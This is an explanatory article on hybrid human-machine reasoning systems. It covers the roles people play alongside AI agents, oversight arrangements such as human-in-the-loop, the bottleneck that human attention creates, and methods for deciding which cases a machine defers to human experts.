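# Human participation in hybrid human-machine reasoning systems

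## What a hybrid reasoning system is

In a hybrid reasoning system, people and machines each do part of the reasoning behind one answer or decision. In a hospital, for example, a program screens skin images and a dermatologist decides on those it marks as suspicious. At a social media company, software flags posts and human moderators judge the ones whose meaning depends on context. The machine part may be a simple classifier, which sorts cases into categories, or a large language model, which produces text and can work through a problem in words. The human part may be one specialist or several hundred people paid by the task.

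Engineers, psychologists, computer scientists and management scholars have all studied such systems, mostly apart from one another, and their vocabularies overlap untidily.

### Nodes, links and agents

The nodes of the system are its participants, whether people or machine components, and the links are the channels between them. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review that applies network science to mixed teams, describes links as a communications engineer would, by their capacity (how much can pass in a given time) and their noise level (how much gets lost or garbled on the way). Both depend heavily on whether the link connects machines, people, or one of each. Machine components can exchange long messages quickly and with almost no loss. Between a person and a machine, the person's attention limits how much can pass, and some meaning is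 lost in translation between ordinary language and the model's internal representations. People send each other rich and noisy signals, and trust affects how they receive them.

A wiring diagram doesn't show how much of a hybrid system's traffic reaches the person. In a system of ten machine components and one person, with every node linked to every other, 45 of the 55 links join two machines and 10 reach the person. The machine-to-machine links are also faster, so nearly all the traffic can pass between machines without the person seeing it, even if the diagram puts the person in the middle.

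*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid decision-making, uses "agent" for every participant, human or machine. It means only something that can act on the system, with no claim about intentions. Current writing on AI mostly uses the word more narrowly, for an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and uses tools (a search engine, a database, a code interpreter) on its own. The narrow sense is more useful, since "node" already covers every participant.

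When one person uses a tool, that person makes all the judgements. A spreadsheet adds up a column, but its user decides which column to add and what the total means. In a hybrid system, some of the judgement happens elsewhere, and people receive the results of reasoning they did not do. When the screening program passes an image as harmless, for example, a dermatologist may never look at it. The boundary is not sharp. The same language model is close to a tool when a lawyer uses it to tidy a paragraph, and a node when it selects which of 4,000 documents the lawyer will read. A rough test is whether the machine's part includes a judgement on which competent people could differ.

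### Hybrid intelligence

Hybrid intelligence, the best-known neighbouring term, is narrower. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) define it as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, provided that the combination gets better results than either could separately and that both keep improving by learning from each other. They also stress that the work is collective, so what each participant does depends on what the others do. The participants' goals can differ, as when a person teaches a game-playing program by using adversarial tactics against it.

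The main example given for this definition is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It first learned from the moves of expert players. Later, against world-class opponents, it played moves that no professional had thought of, and professionals then changed their own style. AlphaGo fits the part of the definition about mutual learning very well, but it fits the part about joint work less well because people and the program never chose a move together.

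*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that the learning condition excludes most systems that use human and machine intelligence together. Its example is Teachable Machine, software that lets a user train a classifier by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. The classifier improves but the user learns nothing new, so the pair doesn't meet the condition. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, leave mutual learning out of their definition and instead require that the machine augment people rather than replace them, and that the two together reach goals neither could reach alone.

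Both definitions include only systems that succeed. If a clinic's doctors did worse with a diagnostic program than the program would have done alone, neither definition would count the clinic as hybrid intelligence, even though its designers would need to understand what went wrong. The term "hybrid reasoning system" describes only who does the reasoning. Whether the system achieves complementarity, meaning that person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone, has to be measured.

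### Where the idea came from

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a log of his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting data. Once he spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) drew on the log to propose a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work between decisions.

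Licklider also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations, and designers still do. He reasoned that each kind of situation is rare, but there are many kinds, and their probabilities add up. If 200 kinds of improbable situation each occur once in 10,000 cases, they make up about 2 per cent of all cases (200 × 0.0001 = 0.02), or about 20 a day in a system that handles 1,000 cases daily.

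Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man", the machine only extends the human arm or eye, as a tool does. In "humanly extended machines", engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so operators did the tasks that could not feasibly be automated. The second description fits many present-day jobs. Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate in the distant future, and guessed that the useful period of partnership before then might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

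In human-based computation, a program runs until it reaches a step it cannot do, sends that step to a person, and uses the reply as data. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person gives a problem to a computer and interprets the result. In early versions, the computer generated variations of a picture and a viewer chose which ones to keep. Later, the reCAPTCHA service asked web users to prove they were human by typing words from scanned books that character-recognition software could not read, which also helped digitise the books. Markets for small paid tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, let programs buy human steps in bulk, and people built elaborate crowd workflows on them. The person in such a system supplies a judgement on request and may not know what it is for.

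A third line of work concerned undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the device for short stretches while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. For example, an operator taught an experimental arm at their MIT laboratory to unscrew a nut by recording a few positions and a rule. The arm was to turn the nut, pull, and turn again if the pull met more than a set force, which meant the nut was still on the bolt. The arm then worked alone, but the operator could take control at any moment by pulling the stick.

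This work produced a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. At level 10 it determines whether the job needs doing, does all of it if so, and determines whether to tell anyone. The scale became so standard a reference that it seems to have troubled its originator, Sheridan, who later explained that he had never intended it as "a prescription for designing automation" (reported in Canellas and Haga, 2020). The scale also covers only one person working with one computer on one task, which is a shrinking share of cases.

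### What language-model agents changed

The computer Licklider described needed someone to foresee every alternative. An agent built on a language model receives a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, selects tools and determines when the task is complete. The agent therefore does much of the formulating that Licklider reserved for people, and a person who looks only at the final output misses most of the decisions that produced it.

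Hemmatian and colleagues note that human participants are fixed in number and roughly independent, whereas an operator can clone, reset and reconfigure AI nodes at will. A group of thirty nodes may therefore consist of near-copies of one model, whose agreement is barely more evidence than a single copy's answer.

The scarce resource has also changed, from the computer's time to the person's. In 1960 a computer was too fast and too expensive to reserve for one person, so many users shared it. Now one person divides their time among many agents. Fan-out is the number of machine components that one person directs or checks. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that output rises with fan-out, but that verification work accumulates for the one person, who then catches a smaller share of the errors. Agents can also hand work to further agents, to any depth. If each handover has a 97 per cent chance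 of keeping the original instruction intact, independently of the others, the instruction has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving five handovers (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Longer chains also make it harder to establish who was responsible for what.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act before each decision takes effect, and on the loop when the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. On the 1978 scale, level 5 puts the human in the loop and level 6 puts them on it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or asleep, the decision waits in the first arrangement and goes ahead in the second. An approval gate, a point at which work stops until a person permits it to continue, puts a human in the loop only at that point.

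Usage is looser than these definitions. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both arrangements, along with a "human-in-command" approach, as ways to achieve oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that draws on the same European work, describes the human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision. That wording requires only that a person be able to intervene, so a stop button that nobody has to press might satisfy it. In machine learning, the phrase often has nothing to do with approval. Dellermann and colleagues, for example, apply it to people who label training data or tune a model's settings, long before anyone relies on the model's answers. Anderson and Fort's *Human Where?* (2022) traces the history of these terms and the assumptions that came with them. A reader who is told that a system has a human in the loop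 may therefore need to check when that human acts, and on what.

Often the answer is verification, which means checking whether an output is correct. Punzi and colleagues write the simplest form of it as a function:

ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z → {accept, reject}

Here X represents the possible cases, Y_M the machine's possible predictions, and Z the person's expertise. The dermatologist uses an image, the program's prediction of "melanoma" and her training to decide whether to accept the prediction. The formula doesn't include the time this takes, which varies widely. Checking that a cited page exists is quick, but checking a diagnosis can take as long as making it from scratch.

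Verifying everything is seldom possible, so a good deal hangs on whether the machine's stated confidence means anything. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A machine is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = c) = c

If a machine is well calibrated, about 285 of every 300 answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence should be right. If only 255 are right, the true rate is 85 per cent and the machine is overconfident. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful for choosing which answers to check. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives every answer 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help people find the wrong answers. People's trust in a machine can also match its reliability or fail to match it, and accepting a wrong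 output is called overreliance.

### A service with 1,000 questions a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000 expert questions a day (all numbers here are invented). Without human help, the machine answers 90 per cent correctly and sends out 100 wrong answers a day. Two experts working 8 hours each have 960 minutes between them. At 6 minutes per question, they can handle 160 questions, or 16 per cent of the day's total. Covering all 1,000 would take 100 hours a day, or twelve and a half experts working without breaks.

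If the service picks the 160 cases at random, they will contain on average 16 of the 100 wrong answers. Even if the two full-time specialists never made a mistake, they would correct only those 16, the other 84 would still go out, and accuracy would rise from 90 to 91.6 per cent. Whether they can do better depends first on whether they answer questions themselves, check the machine's answers, or direct the work before any answer exists. It also depends on which 160 cases reach them, and on whether anything in the machine's output can identify the 100 wrong answers. The service also has to decide whose answer goes out when an expert and the machine disagree, and whether the expert may hold back an answer or stop the service.

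## Positions a person can hold in the system

A person's position in a hybrid system determines what information they get and what they can still change. Many people hold several positions in one afternoon, and you can rarely tell which from their job title.

| Position | What reaches the person | What the person passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Setter of goals | The problem, before work starts | Aims, limits and a test for when the work is done |
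| Director of many agents | Plans, questions and results from each agent | Tasks, corrections and choices between results |
| Contributor among peers | Findings from other people and from machines | Findings and objections of their own |
| Expert consulted on hard cases | Cases the machine did not settle | An answer to each case |
| Gatekeeper | Material on its way into or out of a group of agents | Whatever they let through |
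| Supervisor | The agents' outputs, or a sample of them | Corrections, or an order to stop |
| Final judge | A finished answer, perhaps with reasons | Acceptance, rejection or a changed answer |

Most of the theory about how these positions differ comes from Hemmatian and colleagues, and much of it is untested. They derived their predictions by comparing studies of human groups with studies of groups of AI agents. They label several predictions as conjectures, including those about hubs, one person directing many agents, gatekeepers and supervisors, and sending hard cases to people. The existing experiments on mixed human-AI groups are mostly small and short.

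### Setting the goals

A person who sets goals works before there is any output to check. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 30 of the 100 daily errors in the 1,000-question service come from one unclear instruction. The instruction is to apply "current" rules, and the machine includes rules that a regulator has announced but not yet brought into force. An expert who spends an hour rewriting that sentence prevents 30 errors a day, whereas both experts together remove 16 by checking random answers all day. But a badly chosen goal can affect all 1,000 answers, and the person who chose it may not see any of them.

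Goals often fail because the person setting them leaves something out. People who work together rely on common ground and mention only what the other person is unlikely to know. Hemmatian and colleagues cite prompting research in which people who did the same with a language model, trusting it to fill the gaps, tended to fail. Explicit, detailed instructions work better but take more time to write. Hemmatian and colleagues also cite evidence that people become less honest when they act through an AI system, because the system appears to be the one acting.

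Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how much of the planning people still do in programming work. It analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done, while execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

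This is close to the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960, except that the agent now makes nearly a third of the decisions he reserved for people. A typical session had about four turns. In each, one instruction from the user led to around ten actions by the agent and 2,400 words of output. The agent took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

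The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. A novice's instruction typically led to 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of that gap disappears in a regression that controls for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the scale then comes with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output, or roughly 41 and 63 per cent more over the four steps from novice to expert.

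Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The difference by occupation was smaller, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions and other people in about 26 per cent.

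These figures are weaker evidence that expertise leads to success than they seem. The model rated both from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent more often than the reverse. A user may therefore look more expert because the session happened to go well. The researchers compared sessions of similar kind, value and date, but that does not remove this problem. They also could not observe whether anyone later used the code, and they left out automated runs, in which people presumably make fewer decisions.

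### Directing many agents

A person who directs many agents receives their results and assigns the next tasks. The more agents there are, the more results the director has to check. Layers of delegation can also hide information from the director. If a lead agent divides its task among five others and returns one summary, the director sees only what the lead agent selected from their results, and may never learn that two of the five disagreed.

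In network terms the director is a hub, a node that many others connect to, and software can be one too. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that human and software hubs behave differently, starting from experiments on human groups searching for solutions. When a problem had one good solution and every improvement led towards it, densely connected groups did best because good ideas spread quickly. When a problem had many tempting but mediocre solutions, sparsely connected groups did better because their members heard about each other's ideas later and so kept looking in different places.

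An AI hub has much the same effect as dense connections. Suppose ten agents are looking for the cause of a fault in a payment system, and after two minutes one reports a plausible bug. An AI hub can tell the other nine within seconds, and all ten then work on that bug. A human hub might take twenty minutes to read the report, and by then another agent may have found the real cause. On an easy problem, the delay only wastes time. A human hub also gives the group someone who is answerable for the result and may notice that something looks odd. The operator can copy an AI hub to double its capacity, but the copy will have the same blind spots.

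Hemmatian and colleagues propose deliberately diversifying an AI hub so that it does not push every agent towards the first good answer. They also conjecture that a mixed group drifts towards the machines' pace unless its designers impose checkpoints at a human pace. Team experiments they cite give some support to the broader idea that it matters who holds the central positions. Performance improved most when the members best at inferring what others know and intend held the positions through which most communication passed.

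### The narrowest cut

Faster agents do little for a group that is waiting for a person to absorb the agents' findings. Ayaso, Shah and Dahleh (2011) describe a mathematical limit of this kind in *Distributed Computation Under Bit Constraints*. In their setting, each node starts with its own measurement and must estimate a function of all the measurements, such as their average, by exchanging messages over noisy channels. They derived a minimum time for this task that applies to any method of communication.

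The argument takes a few steps, which Xu and Raginsky (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Distributed Function Computation*, set out in general form. Draw a line that divides the nodes into two groups, S and everyone else. Whatever S needs to learn from the others must cross that line. Add up the capacities of the links that carry messages across it into S, and call the total C_S. In T steps, at most T × C_S bits can cross. If the nodes in S need I bits of information about the answer that they do not already have, then

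T ≥ I / C_S

Every way of dividing the network gives a minimum time, and the largest of these minimums is the one that binds.

In a hypothetical group of one person and ten agents, the agents exchange 100 findings a minute over each link, but the person can absorb only 2 a minute from all the agents combined. If the person needs 120 separate findings before agreeing to an answer, the group needs at least an hour, even if the agents become ten times faster. Combining the 120 findings into 30, without losing anything the person needs, reduces the minimum to 15 minutes.

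Conductance puts the same idea into one number for the whole network. For each possible dividing line, take the capacity across it and divide by the number of nodes on the smaller side. The conductance Φ is the lowest value this gives:

Φ = min C_S / |S|, over all groups S containing at most half the nodes

Dividing by the number of nodes accounts for how much information has to cross the line. If each node in S holds b bits that the other side needs, then b × |S| bits must cross, which takes at least b × |S| / C_S steps. The worst dividing line therefore sets a minimum of b / Φ steps, and halving the conductance doubles that minimum. In the example, the line around the person has a ratio of 2 / 1 = 2, if the person can also send only 2 findings a minute. A line that separates five agents from the other five and the person crosses 25 links between agents and has a ratio of about 25 × 100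 / 5 = 500, which is 250 times as high, so the person is the bottleneck.

Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that the performance of a hybrid group is limited by its lowest-capacity cut, which they expect to find between the people and the machines. The theorem itself covers a narrower case, in which every node knows the joint probability distribution of all the measurements and follows a fixed rule for encoding messages. An expert reading a chat window hardly fits that description. The theorem also measures only information about the answer. If the answer is yes or no, the missing information is at most one bit, which even a very slow link can carry quickly. The link to the person becomes a serious limit when the person needs the grounds for an answer or has knowledge of their own to contribute. A company could remove the bottleneck by showing its experts only the conclusions, but the experts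 could then no longer check them.

The time a network needs depends on distance as well as capacity. Xu and Raginsky showed that analyzing a single line dividing the network ignores the time information takes to travel between distant nodes. In large networks with noisy links, the minimum time also grows with the diameter, the number of links between the two most distant nodes. Putting three layers of agents between a person and the data therefore adds delay even if every link is fast.

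### Contributing among peers

Peers exchange findings, and none of them directs the others. *Networked Intelligence* (Choudhury, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this arrangement at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, using a system called Mycelium. Researchers and AI agents wrote entries into a shared record, each with a type (such as observation, hypothesis or open question) and a link to the data or earlier entries it was based on. The software looked for entries relevant to someone else's work and automatically posted them in that person's chat. When two people's conclusions conflicted, it kept both.

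Three biologists used Mycelium for one week to study why a bacterium, *Pseudomonas putida*, accumulates the chemical gluconate outside its cells. One analysed measurements of 4,495 proteins, another worked on gene regulation, and the third handled chemical measurements and the design of experiments. The regulation expert noticed that the genes expected to take up gluconate were not switching on. Mycelium passed this to the protein expert, who had found that the corresponding proteins were missing from the strongest signals. Either result alone looked like a failure to find something, but together they supported an explanation. The third expert's measurements then showed which strains produced the most gluconate, and the protein expert moved from asking which proteins differed to asking which were worth altering. The third expert used the combined findings to write an experiment plan.

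For comparison, Choudhury and colleagues gave the Mycelium team's data to two standalone agents, telling only one to integrate its findings as a multidisciplinary team would. All three runs used the same language model, but the standalone agents used a higher reasoning setting. The researchers listed 26 findings, hypotheses and decision rules from the runs and scored each run on each item from 0 (absent) to 4 (actionable). The Mycelium team's record contained 25 of the items, against 17 for the agent told to think like a team and 18 for the other. The team's record had 17 items that scored 3 or more, meaning ready for an experiment, against 9 and 11 for the agents. Average scores on the items each run contained were close, at 2.72 for the team and 2.47 and 2.61 for the agents, so the team's advantage was mainly breadth.

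Choudhury and colleagues do not state who did the scoring, whether the scorers knew which run they were reading, or how closely they agreed. The three biologists are co-authors of the paper. The list of 26 findings came from the runs themselves, which favours whichever run produced the most material. No condition had the same experts working without the routing, so what Mycelium added cannot be separated from what three specialists add in a week. Pooling the two standalone agents' findings, which a laboratory could do cheaply, gives 20 of the 26. The study also covers only one case, with one team and one bacterium.

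The item missing from the team's record is that the bacterium needs oxygen, but the platform intended for the experiments is anaerobic. The agent told to think like a team raised this problem. The scoring covered only what people and agents had made explicit, so the experts may have known about the problem without writing it down.

Choudhury and colleagues concede that efficiency alone doesn't justify a network, because one model with a large enough context window might read everything and find the same connections. They argue that a network adds something one model cannot if its members make independent errors, so that their agreement is real evidence, or if the relevant knowledge cannot all go into one context. For example, a partner institution may not release its data, or a technician may know how an instrument behaves but never have written it down.

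Their own study fits these conditions only partly. The experts had different training, but they all used the same language model, which may have introduced the same mistakes into all three lines of work. The standalone agents received the same datasets as the team, so the only information unavailable to them was the experts' own knowledge.

What reaches a peer depends on the routing, and the position fails when the routing is poor. Too little leaves people unaware of each other's results, and too much buries them. Choudhury and colleagues propose sending a finding v to person j only if it is worth more than a threshold τ:

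Δ = V_j(H_j ⊕ v) − V_j(H_j) > τ

V_j is the expected value of the best action open to that person, calculated first with their current beliefs H_j and then with those beliefs updated by v. This works for good news, such as a finding that raises the value of the best available experiment from 0.5 to 0.7, which gives a Δ of 0.2. But suppose the person is about to run an experiment they value at 0.8, and a finding shows that it is worth only 0.1, while an alternative is worth 0.4. The best available value falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so Δ is −0.4 and the rule withholds the finding, even though it would have improved the person's choice by 0.3. A better rule would compare the new best action with the old choice, valuing both with the updated beliefs.

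The ratio of people to machines also matters. Hemmatian and colleagues report that a few well-placed AI agents can help a human group coordinate, but that trust and shared understanding decline when people become the minority. A person among many agents may also be outnumbered on every question by near-copies of one model, which makes a sound objection look eccentric.

### Answering the hard cases

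An on-call expert sees only the cases that the machine hands over, or "defers". Hemmatian and colleagues call this arrangement an escalation funnel and conjecture that it concentrates the hardest and highest-stakes cases on people. Because the machine's confidence usually determines which cases it defers, they also expect badly calibrated confidence to send the wrong cases to the expert without anyone noticing.

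Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong answers in the 1,000-question service come with low confidence and 60 with high confidence. Even if the experts receive every low-confidence case and never make a mistake, the service still sends out 60 wrong answers, and the experts can't tell this from the cases they see.

The experts will also make mistakes, probably more often than usual. Someone who is right on 97 per cent of ordinary questions might be right on only 80 per cent of the questions that a good machine cannot answer. On 160 such questions, that person would make about 32 errors, not the 5 expected from their ordinary record. An employer who plans the service from that record will overestimate what the experts can contribute. The machine may also pass on a question without the documents it tried and rejected, leaving the expert without the context that made the question hard.

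### Gatekeeping and supervision

Gatekeepers and supervisors both stand between a group of agents and everyone else. A gatekeeper decides what goes into and out of the group, as when an editor chooses which documents a set of research agents may read. A supervisor examines what the agents produce and corrects it, as when the editor reads the agents' conclusions before other agents build on them.

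Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that the two roles control different quantities. Gatekeeping governs how much material flows and how varied it is, while supervision governs how far errors spread. A small model, which is not theirs, shows how the roles interact. Suppose λ wrong items enter the group each day. The supervisor catches a share c of all wrong items before anyone uses them, and each one that escapes leads to k new wrong findings. Each wrong item then produces R = k(1 − c) further ones on average. If R is below 1, the total number of wrong items that eventually results from one day's intake is

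λ(1 + R + R² + …) = λ / (1 − R)

With 5 wrong items a day, 3 uses of each and a supervisor who catches 70 per cent, R is 0.9 and the total is 50. A gatekeeper who halves the intake reduces the total to 25, but probably keeps out some good material as well. Raising the supervisor's catch rate to 80 per cent instead reduces the total to 12.5. If the supervisor catches only 60 per cent, R is 1.2, and errors multiply faster than anyone removes them. A gatekeeper can then delay the growth in errors but can't prevent it without blocking all intake.

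The best position for a person depends on which failure matters most. A gatekeeper suits a system at risk of receiving too much poor or repetitive input, and a supervisor suits one at risk of errors that nobody notices. A gatekeeper who admits only reliable documents can't stop an agent from misreading them. A supervisor who checks every conclusion doesn't help a group of agents that keeps reading the same three sources. The checking also slows the system down, which makes matters worse if the problem is low throughput (the number of cases the system completes in a given time). Gatekeepers can also cause a problem if they admit only what looks familiar, because the agents then lose unusual material that might have changed their conclusion.

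In practice the roles overlap, since a person who holds back a bad report before it leaves the system both limits the flow and stops an error. The distinction is still useful when someone has to decide where to spend limited hours.

### Judging the finished answer

A final judge must act on every output before it is released, while a supervisor can let most outputs pass without looking at them. The judge sees only a narrow selection of what the system considered. If a group of agents considers five diagnoses and presents one, a doctor can reject it, but she cannot choose one of the others unless someone shows it to her. She may also be unable to tell whether the agents had good reasons for rejecting the others. The position is strongest when the judge can inspect the alternatives and ask for more work, and has time to do both.

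Without those powers, a judge who only signs off at the end may be there mainly to take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent, while the system goes on behaving as before. Hemmatian and colleagues describe this with Elish's term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The European Patent Office's *Hybrid Human-Computer Learning System* (2024), the record of a patent application dating to 2020, describes a system that arranges human experts in layers. Experts in the first layer each solve a task alone, and those in the following layers assess and rank the solutions. The software selects the experts, controls communication between them and generates the final solution from the results. The record contains no trial results.

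The later layers can rank only what the first layer gives them. If five first-layer experts are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on about 99 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99), and good ranking could then pick out the right answer. If the five share a gap in their training and all fail on the same 20 per cent of tasks, ranking their answers cannot raise accuracy above 80 per cent.

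## Deciding which cases go to a person

The simplest deferral rule is a confidence threshold. The machine answers if its confidence is at least, say, 80 per cent, and otherwise hands the case to a person. A program that gives each case one score between 0 and 1 needs two thresholds. A skin-screening program might report "harmless" below 0.1 and "melanoma" above 0.9, and leave the cases in between to the dermatologist. Punzi and colleagues call the part of the system that makes this choice an orchestrator. In the designs they describe, either the machine or the person decides each case alone, so nobody has to reconcile two answers.

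The benefit of a threshold depends on how many of the machine's errors it sends to a person. At the service with 1,000 questions a day, the machine makes 100 errors and the experts have time for 160 questions. Suppose the experts are right on 95 per cent of ordinary questions, and the machine's 160 least confident answers include 60 of its 100 errors.

| Cases the experts answer | Expert accuracy on them | Expert errors | Machine errors on the other 840 | Total errors |
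|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at random | 95% | 8 | 84 | 92 |
| 160 least confident | 95% | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| 160 least confident | 85% | 24 | 40 | 64 |

Random routing barely reduces the 100 errors the machine would make alone. Routing by confidence halves them if experts do as well on hard questions as on ordinary ones, as the middle row assumes. The last row makes the more realistic assumption that experts do worse on hard questions, and the improvement is a third smaller.

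All three rows follow from one formula. If experts answer n cases, the number of errors they remove is

n × (a_H − a_M)

where a_H is the experts' accuracy on those n cases and a_M is the machine's accuracy on the same cases. The machine is right on 100 of its 160 least confident answers, or 62.5 per cent, so experts who are right on 85 per cent remove 160 × 0.225 = 36 errors. Experts who were right on fewer than 62.5 per cent of these cases would make the service worse, however good their overall record.

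### The optimal rule

The same comparison works for a single case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if consultations cost nothing, a system makes the fewest errors when it defers every case x for which

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(machine is right | x)

The expected number of errors is the sum of the chances of error on each case, and the choice made on one case does not affect any other. Choosing whoever is more likely to be right on each case therefore minimizes that sum. At a tie, either choice will do. Both probabilities depend on x, the information the machine has. A dermatologist can also feel the lesion and question the patient, but the rule has to estimate from the image alone how much that will help.

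A confidence threshold follows this rule only if the expert is equally likely to be right on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give an example where this condition fails. A program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a threshold sends them to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse, the program should answer despite its low confidence. Suppose the machine has a 55 per cent chance of being right on one case and the expert 50 per cent, while on another the machine has 75 per cent and the expert 98. A threshold at 70 per cent sends the first case to the expert and leaves the second to the machine, and both choices are wrong.

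Experts also cost money. Let c be the cost of a consultation as a fraction of the cost of an error. The rule becomes: defer if

P(expert is right | x) − P(machine is right | x) > c

If a wrong answer costs $40 and a consultation costs $6, c is 6/40, or 0.15. A case goes to the expert if the machine has a 62 per cent chance of being right and the expert has an 85 per cent chance, because the difference of 23 percentage points is greater than c. If the chances are 80 and 90 per cent, the difference is only 10 points, so the case stays with the machine even though the expert is more likely to be right.

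A limit on the experts' time has the same effect as a cost. With room for 160 cases, the service should rank all 1,000 by the difference between the two probabilities and defer the top 160. If the difference on the last of these is 0.12, the service is in effect charging 0.12 of an error per consultation. When cases arrive one at a time, the charge should rise as work piles up in front of the expert, as it does in the rule derived by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*

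### Learning the rule from past cases

Nobody knows the two probabilities in advance, so the system has to estimate them from past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. An older method, rejection learning, trains a program with a fixed penalty for every case it passes on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced that fixed penalty with the expert's actual loss on the case, and called the result learning to defer. Training minimises

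Σ [(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × (expert's loss + γ)]

over all past cases, where s is 1 if the program defers and 0 if it answers, and γ is an optional charge per deferral. If the expert's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to rejection learning.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of health-insurance patients. They had no real experts, so they simulated one by training a second program with extra information. In one test they made this simulated expert unreliable by randomly flipping 30 per cent of its decisions on younger defendants, or on male patients. The deferring program then sent the expert fewer cases from the affected group. The best combinations were also more accurate than either the machine or the simulated expert alone, although the expert was less accurate overall than the machine. But the extra information about defendants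 was whether they had reoffended violently, which reveals part of the answer and which no judge knows when setting bail. The size of the benefit is therefore weak evidence about real courts.

Training the machine on its own can waste its limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag examined a shortcut that does this, then trains a second model to predict when the expert is right and compares the two confidence scores. Suppose a simple model can learn to handle only one of two groups of patients, and the expert is already perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and does badly on both, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the model can be fitted to the smaller one.

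Their own method adds one more output, "defer", to the machine's list of possible answers. The loss on each training example is

L = −log p_correct − [expert was right] × log p_defer

Here p_correct and p_defer are the shares of probability that the network gives to the correct answer and to deferral, and the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares settle at

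p_i = P(answer i is correct) / (1 + P_H) and p_defer = P_H / (1 + P_H)

where P_H is the expert's chance of being right. The denominators are equal, so picking the largest share follows the optimal rule. If the machine's best answer has a 60 per cent chance and the expert 80, the shares are 0.6 / 1.8 ≈ 0.33 and 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44, and the system defers.

One test involved sorting small photographs into ten categories. The researchers simulated a typical person by sampling from real crowdworkers' labels, which gave an accuracy of 95.2 per cent. Their method reached 96.3 per cent, while using separate confidence scores reached 95.1 per cent, no better than the simulated person alone. However, their method sent 48 per cent of the images to the person, more than twice the 21 per cent sent when using separate confidence scores, and the test did not penalise the extra human work.

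Routing can also shift errors from one group of people to another. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on detecting offensive tweets, innocent tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other innocent tweets. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 points for a simulated expert. When separate confidence scores were used to divide the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points, which checking the classifier and the expert separately would not have revealed.

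### Several experts, and experts who change

When there are several experts, the system also has to learn which cases each one handles well. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that training normally requires every expert to answer every example. With five experts, 10,000 examples and 6 minutes per answer, that would take 5,000 hours of expert time. The paper proposes algorithms that ask only some of the experts about each example.

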